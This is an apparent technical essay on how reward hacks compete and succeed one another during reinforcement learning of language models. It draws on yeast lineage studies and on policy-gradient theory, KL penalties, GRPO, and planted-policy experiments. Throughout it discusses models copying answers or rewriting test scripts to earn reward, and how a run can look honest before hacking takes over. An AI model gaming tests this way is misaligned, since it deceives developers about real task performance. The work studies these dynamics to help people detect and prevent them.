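Levy, Blundell and colleagues, in *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking*, measured competition among families of yeast cells. They inserted about 500,000 different DNA barcodes into the cells, one per cell, at the same place in the genome. A cell passes its barcode to its descendants, so counting barcodes shows how common each family, or lineage, is. They split the barcoded cells into two replicate populations of about 100 million cells each and grew them for about 168 generations with limited glucose. Every 8 generations or so, they moved a small part of each population to fresh medium.

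Most lineages declined. About 5% had acquired a beneficial mutation that took hold, and these grew exponentially at first. In one replicate, Levy and colleagues identified about 25,000 beneficial mutations and estimated the growth advantage of each. To check the method, they competed each of 33 clones directly against a reference strain. The two sets of estimates agreed well, with an R² of 0.81.

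Mutations with an advantage of 2–5%, about 20,000 in one replicate and 11,000 in the other, drove the early rise in average fitness. After about generation 72, cells with an advantage of around 10% began to outcompete the cells carrying these mutations, although they came from far fewer mutations, about 5,000 and 3,000. By generation 112 the average fitness was more than 5% above that of the ancestor, so every cell in the 2–5% class was growing more slowly than average. By about generation 132 this class had shrunk to a small fraction of the population. These cells kept their full advantage over the ancestor, but average fitness had risen above theirs, just as the average reward rises above B's reward in the five-behavior example.

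Levy and colleagues also give a rule for which advantage s is most common at time t. It is the one that maximizes

s t + log μ(s),

where μ(s) is the rate at which mutations with advantage s arise. This is the upper-envelope rule, with growth advantage in place of reward and mutation rate in place of starting share. Mutations with small advantages lead early because they are frequent. Including the 2–5% class raises the estimated rate of beneficial mutations about fiftyfold compared with counting only those above 5%. Mutations with an advantage below 2% had almost no chance, because the average fitness passed them before they could become established.

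The rule describes classes of mutations better than individual ones. For the first 80 generations, average fitness rose almost identically in the two replicates, because thousands of small mutations averaged out. It then diverged, because by generation 112 only about 100 of the most beneficial mutations were driving it, and each had arisen at a random time. The measurements also support the assumption of fixed rewards up to about generation 100, since they were consistent with advantages that did not depend on how common the other types were.

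Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013), in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, followed competition over a longer period. They sequenced 40 populations at 12 times over 1,000 generations. Fourteen populations had about a million cells each, and 26 had about 100,000. Their method detected mutations that reached roughly 10% of a population. Of the 1,020 mutations detected, only 253 spread to the whole population. Some of the others were still present at the end, but many had risen to a substantial share and then disappeared as competing lineages grew. This process, called clonal interference, also occurs in Lenski's bacteria.

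Competition was stronger in the larger populations, where more beneficial mutations arose: 19% of the mutations in the cell nucleus spread to the whole population, compared with 27% in the smaller populations. Mutations often rose and fell in groups, which Lang and colleagues call cohorts, because cells that carried one mutation in a group usually carried the others. The researchers crossed evolved cells from one population with the ancestor to separate three mutations that had risen together. Two of them increased growth. The third had no effect and had spread only because it was in the same cells as the other two, so a mutation's rising share does not show that the mutation itself is beneficial.

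### New mutations and recovering lineages

The analogy with training fails mainly because yeast keep acquiring new mutations, so a shrinking lineage can recover, whereas a shrinking behavior under fixed rewards cannot. In one of Lang and colleagues' populations, a lineage with a mutation in the *SPC3* gene spread during the first 300 generations, then lost ground to a rival with mutations in two other genes. Some cells in the *SPC3* lineage then acquired another beneficial mutation, and later one more, and their descendants took over the population and drove the rival extinct.

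New mutations also make populations that start out identical end differently. Ten of the populations began with the same variant of the gene *PDR5* in 15% of cells. The variant took over in three, quickly in two and slowly in one. In two others it rose above 50% before it disappeared, and in the remaining five it disappeared quickly. The replicator equation would give all ten the same curve. The outcome depended partly on which other mutations arose by chance and whether they arose in cells that carried the variant.

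In *The dynamics of adaptive genetic diversity during the early stages*, Blundell, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) tested how much new mutations matter, using the same barcoding method with about 500 million cells per population and limiting either carbon or nitrogen. Thousands of lineages with one beneficial mutation expanded together, and then a handful took over. For the carbon-limited populations, a simulation that included only single mutations predicted a much slower loss of diversity than they observed. Simulations that allowed further mutations reproduced the rapid loss. Genome sequencing confirmed that the dominant lineages contained cells with two beneficial mutations.

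They also measured the share of diploid cells, which have two sets of chromosomes instead of one. This doubling was a frequent mutation with a modest benefit, so diploids spread early. Fitter cells with a single set then began to displace them, but the diploids later recovered. In the simulations that best matched the data, some of the fitter cells had doubled their chromosomes, and some diploids had acquired further beneficial mutations. Like diploid cells, outputs that copy answers form a class, and a class can recover when its members become fitter or members of another class join it.

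In the quasispecies model, every sequence is present after the first generation, so it is closer to a language model in this respect. Jain estimates that a population of N cells with error probability μ per position holds mutants only up to about ln N / |ln μ| changes from the original. For the yeast of Levy and colleagues, with about 10⁸ cells and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per position per generation, this is less than one change, so cells with a particular pair of mutations are normally absent at first. But a language model's softmax gives every possible output some probability from the start, although a training run may not sample the rarest ones for a long time. A hack's share can therefore recover during training without a new behavior appearing. The hack's reward may have changed, or the training algorithm may depart from the replicator equation.

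## How training algorithms change the picture

The replicator equation follows exactly from natural gradient ascent, but language models usually learn from ordinary gradient steps on a limited number of sampled outputs, often with a KL penalty. With ordinary gradient steps, a better rewarded hack can take thousands of times longer to displace an intermediate one than with natural gradient ascent. Sampling makes the timing partly random, and a KL penalty can stop the succession partway.

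### Slow starts under plain policy gradient

In plain softmax policy gradient, each behavior's score changes at the rate w_i (r_i − r̄). The rate includes the share w_i because a behavior contributes to training only through the outputs that show it.

Suppose there are only two behaviors, and the better one has share w and earns D more than the other. Its reward is (1 − w)D above the average, and the other's is wD below. The better behavior's score therefore rises at a rate of D w(1 − w) and the other's falls at the same rate, so the log-odds rise at 2D w(1 − w) instead of the constant rate D of the replicator equation. In terms of the share,

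dw/dt = 2D w² (1 − w)².

If the better behavior starts with odds o = w₀/(1 − w₀), it reaches half of all outputs at

t = (1/D) [ ln(1/o) + (1/o − o)/2 ].

The first term alone is the replicator equation's answer. The second is close to 1/(2w₀) for a rare behavior, and it soon dwarfs the first. With a reward gap of 0.4, the times are:

| Starting share | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
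|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5 | 135 |
| 0.1% | 17.3 | 1,270 |
| 0.01% | 23.0 | 12,500 |
| 0.0001% | 34.5 | 1,250,000 |

Under plain policy gradient, a hack that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as long to take over, rather than a fixed amount of extra time. A training run of ordinary length could therefore end with an intermediate hack at nearly 100% and no sign of the better hack that would eventually replace it.

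The losing behavior also disappears slowly, because its score falls more slowly as it becomes rare. With a gap of 0.4, 1,000 time units after the takeover it still makes up about one output in 800, whereas under the replicator equation it would be practically gone.

### A share that falls and later recovers

With three behaviors and fixed rewards, a behavior's share can also fall and then recover under plain policy gradient. The average reward still never falls, but earning more than the average no longer guarantees that a behavior's share will grow. A rare behavior's score may rise so slowly that its share shrinks while a more common behavior's score rises faster.

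In the main example, honest work earns 0.3, the mild hack 0.6 and the severe hack 1.0. The mild hack starts at one output in a hundred and the severe hack at one in a million. Under plain policy gradient, the mild hack overtakes honest work at about t = 180 instead of 15.3. The severe hack's score hardly changes during this time, but its share rises to about five in a million because honest work loses share faster than the mild hack gains it. Once the mild hack leads, the severe hack's share falls, returning to one in a million by about t = 360 and reaching a low of roughly one in a billion at about t = 800 million. The severe hack then recovers and takes over at about t = 3.1 billion. The mild hack has more than 99.99% of outputs for almost all of that time.

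The severe hack loses ground because of the few honest outputs that remain. They pull the average reward slightly below 0.6, which gives the mild hack a small positive advantage, and the mild hack's large share turns this into a faster rise in score than the severe hack's. The severe hack starts to recover only when honest outputs outnumber severe hacks by less than 8 to 3. For a very rare severe hack, the takeover time is approximately

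t ≈ D₁ w_h(0) w_m(0) / (6 D₂² w_s(0)²),

where D₁ is the gap between honest work and the mild hack (0.3) and D₂ the gap between the two hacks (0.4). The starting share of the severe hack enters as a square, so a tenfold rarer start makes the wait a hundred times longer.

Without the mild hack, the severe hack would compete only with honest work and take over at about t = 714,000, more than 4,000 times sooner than with the mild hack present. A developer who blocks the mild hack therefore removes the main obstacle to the severe hack. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, blocking the mild hack would not change the ratio of severe hacks to honest outputs.

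### Proofs of slow escape

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, studied such delays using exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. In one experiment, they drew random rewards for six actions and ran plain policy gradient from 20 random sets of starting probabilities. Some runs found the best action quickly, but others stayed near a suboptimal corner, where one inferior action has almost all the probability, and took many orders of magnitude longer. They proved that for any learning rate up to 1, there are starting points from which escape takes at least C/(D w*) steps, where C is a constant, D is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, and w* is the best action's starting probability. For three actions with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, they also showed that the region where the best action's probability decreases lies around the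 corner of the 0.9 action.

The delays can be far worse in tasks with several steps. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of situations, each with at most three actions, where the value of acting well early depends on what the policy does later. All actions start equally likely, and the gradients are exact. The time to learn the right action in one situation is at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two situations earlier in the chain, so the total number of training steps grows faster than exponentially with the chain's length. Natural policy gradient avoids this problem, which Li and colleagues take as a reason to prefer methods built on it. The chain was designed to be a hard case, so the theorem does not estimate typical delays.

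Two papers from 2026 return to single-step problems and explain how the policy gets near the wrong corner in the first place. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a best output, a mediocre output that earns more than the starting average, and any number of bad ones. They prove that if the best output starts out rare enough relative to the mediocre one, its probability falls until the mediocre output has nearly all the probability. Training would reach the best output sooner if the mediocre one earned the lowest possible reward, and the time saved can be arbitrarily large. Their numerical experiments confirmed this, with rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Policies stalled at the mediocre output, and they stalled for longer when the best output was rarer. When the mediocre reward was cut to −1, the policy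 went directly to the best output.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that with K actions and a best action that starts at probability x, the delay under plain policy gradient lasts at least on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps. During the delay, the best action's probability shrinks to the order of x^(K−1). For three actions, the delay is of order 1/x², which agrees with the square in the formula above. The theorem is asymptotic, for x approaching zero with everything else fixed, so it does not imply that a language model with thousands of behaviors must wait for astronomically many steps.

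Shang and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model, training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two formatting constraints, such as beginning the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it with only the easier constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When it initially met both about equally often, either reward tended to work well. This is evidence that a moderately rewarded behavior can delay a better one during GRPO training, though the behaviors were not hacks and the comparison changed the rewards. In some further cases with unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed with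 the all-or-nothing reward.

### Updates that shorten the wait

The delay comes from the factor w_i, so the obvious remedy is to remove that factor. Mei and colleagues note that this turns the update into mirror descent, the discrete form of the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues do the same in a neural network by changing one line of the algorithm so that the gradient bypasses the softmax. They tested the idealized version in a game of matching pennies, where a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as an opponent who switches from heads to tails after 40% of the rounds. Plain policy gradient was slow to follow the switch, and adding a third option that always lost made it much slower. With that option, its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of the discrete replicator update stayed constant. A model trained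 with plain policy gradient could be similarly slow to switch when the hack it uses most stops working.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) keeps the factor but weakens the contribution of bad actions. It multiplies each term of the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the action's advantage (its reward minus the average) times its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). A rare action with a below-average reward gets a weight close to 0, so it can no longer help the dominant action stay dominant. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, plain policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape the corner of the 0.9 action, and the weighted version was much faster.

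In the limit where the weights become exactly 0 or 1, Mei and Osband prove an escape bound that depends only logarithmically on how much more common the dominant action is than the best one. However, the bound's denominator contains the total probability of all actions other than the dominant one. If the best action is the only alternative, that total is just the best action's probability, and the weighted update starts no faster than the plain one. The weighting therefore prevents the fall caused by worse behaviors but not the slow start.

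Another remedy is to reuse old samples. In the method that Wang and colleagues analyze, the model draws outputs, takes S gradient steps on them with each output weighted by its reward, and only then draws new ones. If S is large enough, the model comes close to a distribution in which each share is its old value times r_i/r̄. This is again a discrete form of the replicator equation. In the main example, each round would multiply the ratio of severe to mild hacks by 1/0.6, so the severe hack would be as common as the mild one after about 18 rounds. They prove that with S of order 1/x, the number of gradient steps falls from order 1/x^(K−1) to order (1/x) ln(1/x). Refreshing the samples less often, which engineers might do for convenience, could therefore determine whether a rare hack appears within a run.

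All these proofs give each behavior its own score, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many outputs and prompts. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving outputs features that can overlap. If the best and the mediocre output have opposed features, the policy takes longer to reach the best one and may never reach it. If their features are similar, the mediocre output can become more likely without delaying the best one. Copying answers and rewriting the test script both involve looking through the test files, so training on the first might well make the second more likely, but we can't calculate how much from the theory.

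Mei and Osband tested their update on a network with shared parameters. They first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then rewarded correct answers for another 10,000. With plain policy gradient, a longer first phase left more errors at the end, while with their weighting the length of the first phase hardly affected the error rate. They also constructed a two-state problem with one shared parameter in which the plain method finds the best available policy and the weighted one does not, so the guarantee does not hold for networks in general.

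### Honest work as the intermediate behavior

The temporary behavior can also be the desirable one. In a toy setup from 2026, the research group Geodesic gives a model three options: failing the task (reward 0), attempting it honestly (0.8) and hacking (1). The reward for an honest attempt is 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, whereas the hack always works. The model's scores for the three options follow plain softmax policy gradient.

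Geodesic compared runs that split the initial probability of success differently between honest work and hacking. If the two start out equally common, the hack takes over because its reward is higher. If hacking is rare enough at the start, the model learns honest work first. This stage is temporary, because under exact gradients the behavior with the highest reward always takes over eventually.

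For example, suppose the model initially fails in 90% of its outputs, works honestly in 9.9% and hacks in 0.1%. The average reward is about 0.08, so the advantage is 0.72 for honest work and 0.92 for the hack. Each score climbs in proportion to its advantage times its share, so the honest score at first climbs 77 times as fast as the hack's. Honest work overtakes failure at about t = 8. The hack's share rises briefly to 0.17%, drops to about 0.002% as honest work takes over, and later recovers, overtaking honest work at about t = 290,000. Under the replicator equation with the same rewards and starting shares, the hack would overtake honest work at about t = 23.

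A developer who ended this run at t = 1,000 would see almost entirely honest work and a hacking rate well below its starting value. Both observations would be accurate at that time, but they would not show that the reward favors honesty. Geodesic suggests running its simulator for more update steps from a start of this kind, and the trajectories then turn sharply toward the hack.

These calculations use the exact gradient, but real algorithms estimate it from samples. Geodesic therefore also simulated RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. With only one step per batch, RLOO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, up to a constant factor. With small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended far apart. Some happened to sample the hack early, reinforced it and learned it, even though the exact gradient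 led from that point to honest work within the same number of steps. Larger batches and a lower learning rate brought the runs closer to the exact path. In the simulation, when two equally rewarded behaviors started out equally common, which one won out depended on chance.

### Rare behaviors and limited samples

Suppose a training run draws 256 outputs per step. A behavior with a share of one in a million would appear about once every 3,900 steps. If its share did not change, 77% of 1,000-step runs would contain no examples of it.

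Training cannot reward a behavior until it appears. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes this for a method that trains diffusion language models on a buffer of sampled completions. Completions in the buffer compete according to the replicator equation, but a completion outside it contributes no gradient. As the model concentrates on fewer kinds of output, later buffers become narrower, and kinds it has not yet sampled tend to stay out. If each behavior has a separate score and baselines are group averages, an unsampled behavior's score stays fixed, and its share changes only because other scores rise and fall. In a real network, training on similar outputs can still raise or lower that score.

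The first appearance matters much more with large steps than with small ones. If it raises the behavior's log-odds by 0.1, the expected wait for the next appearance only shrinks from 3,900 steps to about 3,500. If it raises them by 5, the expected wait falls to about 26 steps, and the behavior may spread from there. With large steps, the onset of a rare hack therefore depends mostly on when the first example appears, and it can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seeds.

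Sampling also limits how closely any algorithm can follow the replicator equation. To cancel the factor w_i, the algorithm would have to divide each output's contribution by its behavior's share. An output from a one-in-a-million behavior would then be weighted a million times more heavily. The updates would be right on average, but training would go thousands of steps without any signal from that behavior and then make one enormous jump.

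### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO increases the weight of rare successes in a more modest way. Take a group of seven mild hacks that earn 0.6 each and one severe hack that earns 1.0. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation about 0.13, so the severe hack's advantage is 0.35/0.13, or about 2.6. If the severe hack earned only 0.61, its reward would be 0.00875 above the average, but the standard deviation would shrink in the same proportion. For any gap D, the calculation is

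(7D/8) / (√7 D/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

A lone success in a group of eight therefore gets the same advantage regardless of the reward gap's size. The gap still determines which behavior grows, but it no longer affects how fast that behavior grows. Without the division, the hack that earns 0.61 would get an advantage about 300 times smaller.

In very large groups, the division also weakens the penalty on rarity. Rad and colleagues derive that, for two behaviors with rewards of 0 and 1, the share w of the rewarded behavior changes in proportion to [w(1 − w)]^(3/2) instead of [w(1 − w)]^2. With a separate score for each behavior, a rewarded behavior that starts at 0.01% takes over after about 100 time units, compared with 23 under the replicator equation and 12,500 under plain policy gradient. In groups of eight, however, more than 99.9% of groups would initially contain no example of the rare behavior.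 A single example in a group gets an advantage of √7, but such examples occur only in proportion to w, so the takeover takes about 1,900 time units.

The gap matters again if outputs of the same behavior earn different rewards. Suppose the tests give only 0 or 1, and the mild hack passes 60% of the time while the severe hack always passes. A group with a severe hack usually contains several mild hacks that also earned 1, and GRPO gives all of these outputs the same advantage. In the formula of Rad and colleagues, the two behaviors' average advantages differ by the difference in their pass rates divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. While nearly all outputs are mild hacks, this is 0.4/0.49, or about 0.8. Normalization then only doubles the speed, and a severe hack that starts at 0.01% needs about 6,100 time units even in large groups. Whether GRPO hastens the end of an intermediate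 exploit depends on how much rewards vary within each behavior, which cannot be determined from average rewards alone.

### A KL penalty stops the succession

A KL penalty can make an intermediate exploit permanent even under natural gradient ascent. Let training start from the reference model and maximize the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from it:

r̄ − b Σ_i w_i ln( w_i / w_i(0) ).

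The penalty acts like a change in rewards. Behavior i now has an effective reward of r_i − b ln(w_i/w_i(0)), so a behavior earns less the more common it has become. Let x_i be the change in its score since the start. Apart from a term that is the same for every behavior and so does not affect the shares,

dx_i/dt = r_i − b x_i,

and the solution is

x_i(t) = r_i (1 − e^(−bt)) / b.

Without a penalty, the solution would be r_i t. The shares therefore go through exactly the same sequence as before, but on a slower clock. At time t, they are where training without a penalty would have been at the effective time

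τ = (1 − e^(−bt)) / b.

This effective time approaches 1/b but never exceeds it. Plain policy gradient with the same penalty takes a different path but has the same resting point.

In the main example, the mild hack is the most common behavior between t = 15.3 and t = 23.0. If 1/b falls in this interval, which means b is between about 0.043 and 0.065, training stops while the mild hack is still the most common. A weaker penalty lets the severe hack take the lead, and a stronger one leaves honest work as the most common behavior. With b = 0.05, training stops at τ = 20, with 65% mild hacks, 19% severe hacks and 16% honest outputs. The mild hack declines only if b is below about 0.052, because with a larger b, training stops before the mild hack peaks.

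| Penalty strength b | Final effective time 1/b | Honest work | Mild hack | Severe hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 15.9% | 64.8% | 19.3% |
| 0.04 | 25 | 1.7% | 30.7% | 67.6% |

These values of b apply only to rewards on this scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the final shares as halving b. They are not directly comparable with the coefficients in GRPO recipes, which weigh the penalty against normalized advantages.

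Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general form of this dependence for solution strategies in language models. For a fixed penalty, the best strategy's share approaches 100% as its lead in reward over the second best grows relative to b. In the main example, the severe hack ends with a share of at least 99% if b is below about 0.029. In practice, a penalty also does not guarantee stable training. In their experiments, the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models dropped abruptly late in training with several algorithms, including GRPO with a KL penalty.

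The plateau under a KL penalty looks like the one under plain policy gradient, but developers can end it by changing the penalty. If they lower b, effective time immediately starts to advance again, and the severe hack increasingly replaces the mild one. The same happens if they keep b but make the current model the new reference, which allows up to another 1/b of effective time. In the main example with b = 0.05, training would then continue from τ = 20 toward τ = 40, where almost every output rewrites the test script. Plain policy gradient has no penalty to relax, and the mild hack stays dominant until the severe hack has become common enough to compete.

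## Language models built from known policies

Testing the replicator equation on a language model requires knowing each behavior's reward and starting share, which are usually hard to measure. Barzdukas and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the behaviors themselves. They fine-tuned small models to imitate a mixture of policies, each of which begins every answer with its name, and then trained the models with GRPO. The names show how common each policy is at any point in training.

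### Two policies

The simplest mixture contains two policies, Alice and Bob. The tasks are multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark, and each prompt begins with a label, A or B. The same questions appear under both labels. Alice answers correctly under A and refuses under B, and Bob does the opposite.

Barzdukas and colleagues started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. They took 375 questions and wrote a response for every combination of policy and label, which gave 1,500 examples. After fine-tuning on these, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. They then ran GRPO on 480 prompts, all labeled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. Over five random seeds, Alice's share rose to almost 100%. Average accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on prompts labeled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on those labeled B. Training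 on prompts labeled B instead selected Bob.

If Alice's share doubles while Alice's own accuracy stays the same, accuracy under A should also double. It rose less than that because the accuracy tests always took the model's most likely next word, which exaggerates small majorities in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. Training therefore made the model answer as Alice more often but hardly changed Alice's accuracy, as the assumption of fixed rewards requires.

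Three other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In another variant, the policies had no names. One reasoned in English and answered only on A prompts, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only on B prompts. Training on B prompts raised the share of Chinese reasoning from 42% to 97% on B prompts and from 40% to 95% on A prompts. Because the Chinese-reasoning policy refuses on A prompts, accuracy on them dropped from 55% to 11%. The share rose together on both kinds of prompt, which supports describing each policy by a single share.

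### Twenty policies

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a mixture of twenty policies, each of which answered under three of six labels (A to F) and refused under the other three. They trained on A, D and F. The share of ADF, the only policy that answered under all three, rose to almost 100%. Accuracy reached roughly 60% under the trained labels and fell to 0 under the others.

The rewards in this run were unequal and came from a fixed set of tasks, so the replicator equation can be used to predict how the other policies' shares change. Suppose ADF earns 0.6. Nine policies, such as ABD, answer under two of the trained labels and earn 0.4. Another nine, such as ABC, answer under one and earn 0.2, and BCE earns nothing. If each policy starts at 5% of outputs, the average reward is 0.3, so the nine that earn 0.4 should spread at first. Together they should grow from 45% of outputs to about 60%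 at t = 5.7, when ADF has 21%, and then shrink as ADF displaces them.

This would be a rise and fall at fixed rewards, but easy to miss, because each of the nine would rise only from 5% to 6.6%. Barzdukas and colleagues report that training suppressed all the policies other than ADF, but they don't group these policies by reward, so the prediction remains untested.

### Three policies and a change of tasks

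In the third experiment, each question was labeled with a year from 2024 to 2027. The policy Cutoff-2024 answers questions labeled 2024 and refuses later ones, Cutoff-2025 answers those up to 2025, and Cutoff-2026 those up to 2026. The fine-tuning data contained 80% Cutoff-2024, 15% Cutoff-2025 and 5% Cutoff-2026. After fine-tuning, Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on questions labeled 2025 for up to 500 steps, and then on questions labeled 2026 for up to 500 more. Each step used 32 prompts, with eight outputs per prompt.

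The setup was meant to imitate a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent tasks, when the model behaves well only on tasks from before a cutoff date. Retraining such a model might only move the cutoff.

| Stage | Policies that earned reward | Most common policy afterwards | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none (imitation only) | Cutoff-2024 | 78% |
| Training on 2025 | Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 | Cutoff-2025 | 81% |
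| Training on 2026 | Cutoff-2026 | Cutoff-2026 | 96% |

Cutoff-2025 rose from roughly 15% to 81% and then fell to 4% or less. Accuracy on each year improved as the model trained on that year, but stayed at zero for 2027, where all three policies refuse.

The middle policy, Cutoff-2025, rose and then fell. It fell because its reward dropped to zero when the tasks changed, whereas the mild hack in the worked example fell even though its reward never changed. Two policies would have been enough to produce a fall like Cutoff-2025's.

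### Amplification among equally rewarded policies

The first stage can still help distinguish the replicator equation from plain softmax policy gradient. Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 both answer questions labeled 2025, so they earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of Cutoff-2025 to Cutoff-2026 stays at 3 to 1, so Cutoff-2025 can't exceed 75% of outputs. Under plain softmax policy gradient, the ratio grows.

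Barzdukas and colleagues use "concentration" to mean that the best rewarded policies eventually take over under plain softmax policy gradient. They note that this follows from the analysis in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), which handles several equally good actions by adding up their probabilities. They also prove a new result, amplification, for exact gradients and fixed rewards that are not all equal. If two policies both earn the highest reward and one starts out more common, the ratio of the more common to the less common keeps increasing.

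A short proof of amplification appears in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, which shares an author with the paper. Let policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward r*. Their scores rise at the rates w₁(r* − r̄) and w₂(r* − r̄), so

d(η₁ − η₂)/dt = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄).

The right side is positive as long as policy 1 is more common than policy 2 and some worse policy remains. The gap between the scores therefore widens, which further increases the ratio of policy 1 to policy 2.

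The original proof also shows how fast the ratio grows. It uses the reciprocals v_i = e^(−η_i), which change at the rate

dv_i/dt = −(r_i − r̄)/Z, where Z = Σ_j e^(η_j).

Two policies with equal rewards have the same right side, so the difference between their reciprocals never changes. If we choose the scores so that Z starts at 1, the reciprocals start at 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 for Cutoff-2025 and 1/0.05 = 20 for Cutoff-2026, a difference of 13.3. When the reciprocal for Cutoff-2025 has fallen to 1, the one for Cutoff-2026 is 14.3, so Cutoff-2025 is 14.3 times as common as Cutoff-2026.

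Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the more common policy's share approaches 1. Under their assumptions it does, unless the policies start exactly tied. The scores' rates of change, w_i(r_i − r̄), sum to zero, so the total of the scores stays constant. The scores of the worse policies fall without limit, so at least one of the best policies' scores must rise without limit, and its reciprocal must shrink to zero. The most common of the best policies has the smallest reciprocal, so its reciprocal is the one that shrinks to zero. The other best policies' reciprocals stay a fixed distance above it, so their shares shrink to zero.

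The table compares the two rules from the planted starting mixture, at points where the same amount of Cutoff-2024 is left.

| Cutoff-2024 left | Replicator: Cutoff-2025 | Replicator: Cutoff-2026 | Plain gradient: Cutoff-2025 | Plain gradient: Cutoff-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 40% | 45% | 15% | 51% | 9% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 83% | 7% |
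| 1% | 74% | 25% | 96.5% | 2.5% |

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would not change the plain-gradient columns. Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 get the same average advantage, so the division changes how fast training goes but not the sequence of shares, as long as each policy has its own score and sampling noise is small.

### What the 81% can distinguish

The measured 81% is above the replicator equation's limit of 75%. Cutoff-2026 had at most the remaining 19%, so the ratio of the two shares was at least 4.3 to 1. At face value, this favors plain policy gradient.

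However, a small error in the starting mixture could explain the excess. After fine-tuning, the two later policies together made up 22% of outputs. A 3 to 1 split would give them 16.5% and 5.5%. If they had 17.8% and 4.2% instead, the replicator equation would also give 81%. Random sampling during training can also shift the ratio between equally rewarded policies in either direction, as Geodesic found in its simulations.

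The reported shares are also in doubt because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of how it measured them. The main text describes taking them from the model's probabilities, while an appendix describes counting names in completions built from the most likely next word. The second method exaggerates majorities, so it could turn a true 75% into 81%.

How much the ratio grew also depends on how much of Cutoff-2024 was left. If Cutoff-2024 still had 12%, Cutoff-2026 had 7% and the shares match plain policy gradient almost exactly. But if Cutoff-2024 had practically disappeared, the ratio was about 4.3 to 1, much closer to the replicator equation's 3 to 1 than to the nearly 40 to 1 in the last row of the table. The leading shares alone therefore fit either rule.

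A longer first stage would better distinguish the replicator equation from plain policy gradient. Under the replicator equation, extra training on 2025 would leave Cutoff-2026 at about 25%. Under plain policy gradient, Cutoff-2026 would continue to shrink, so the second stage would take longer. If Cutoff-2026 started that stage at 2.5% instead of 25%, it would need about nine times as long to reach half of all outputs.

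### The same mixture at fixed rewards

The temporal mixture could also test displacement without a change of tasks. Suppose training used equal numbers of questions from both years from the start, and a policy earns 0.6 on the questions it answers. Cutoff-2024 would earn 0 on average, Cutoff-2025 0.3 and Cutoff-2026 0.6. Under the replicator equation, Cutoff-2025's share would rise from 15% to 27% at t = 4.6 and then decline, without ever being the largest.

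A larger proportion of 2025 questions would raise the reward of the middle policy, Cutoff-2025. If they made up more than about 60% of the questions, it would lead for a while. At 80%, it would earn 0.48, take the lead at t = 3.5, peak at a 51% share at t = 6.9 and lose the lead to Cutoff-2026 at t = 9.2. Its reward would stay constant, so competition would have to cause the fall in its share. The calculation assumes that the model keeps one set of shares for both years, which the reasoning-language experiment supports but does not prove.

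Even this version would show displacement among planted policies rather than among hacks, because a refusal earns no reward and a correct answer is what the reward was meant to encourage. Fine-tuning also made the policies unusually distinct, whereas a model that discovers hacks on its own may mix them within one output or switch between them depending on the problem. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and synthetic. They removed the artificial labels in one variant and the spoken names in another, but found it difficult to make all the settings more realistic at once.

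### Answer formats learned in pretraining

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied competition between behaviors that models had learned in pretraining. They trained models from scratch on mathematical documents and on sets of solved problems, each set having a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solutions are written in two different styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are written in ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems, mostly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. They tracked the share and accuracy of each format during this training.

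One format usually took over, and in most runs it was the one that was most accurate after pretraining. In one model with 150 million parameters, 62% of solutions were initially in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM displaced OpenMathInstruct1 within the first pass through the training problems. In a model pretrained on all three sets, a KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some prose solutions alongside the dominant TinyGSM format. The replicator equation would predict both results.

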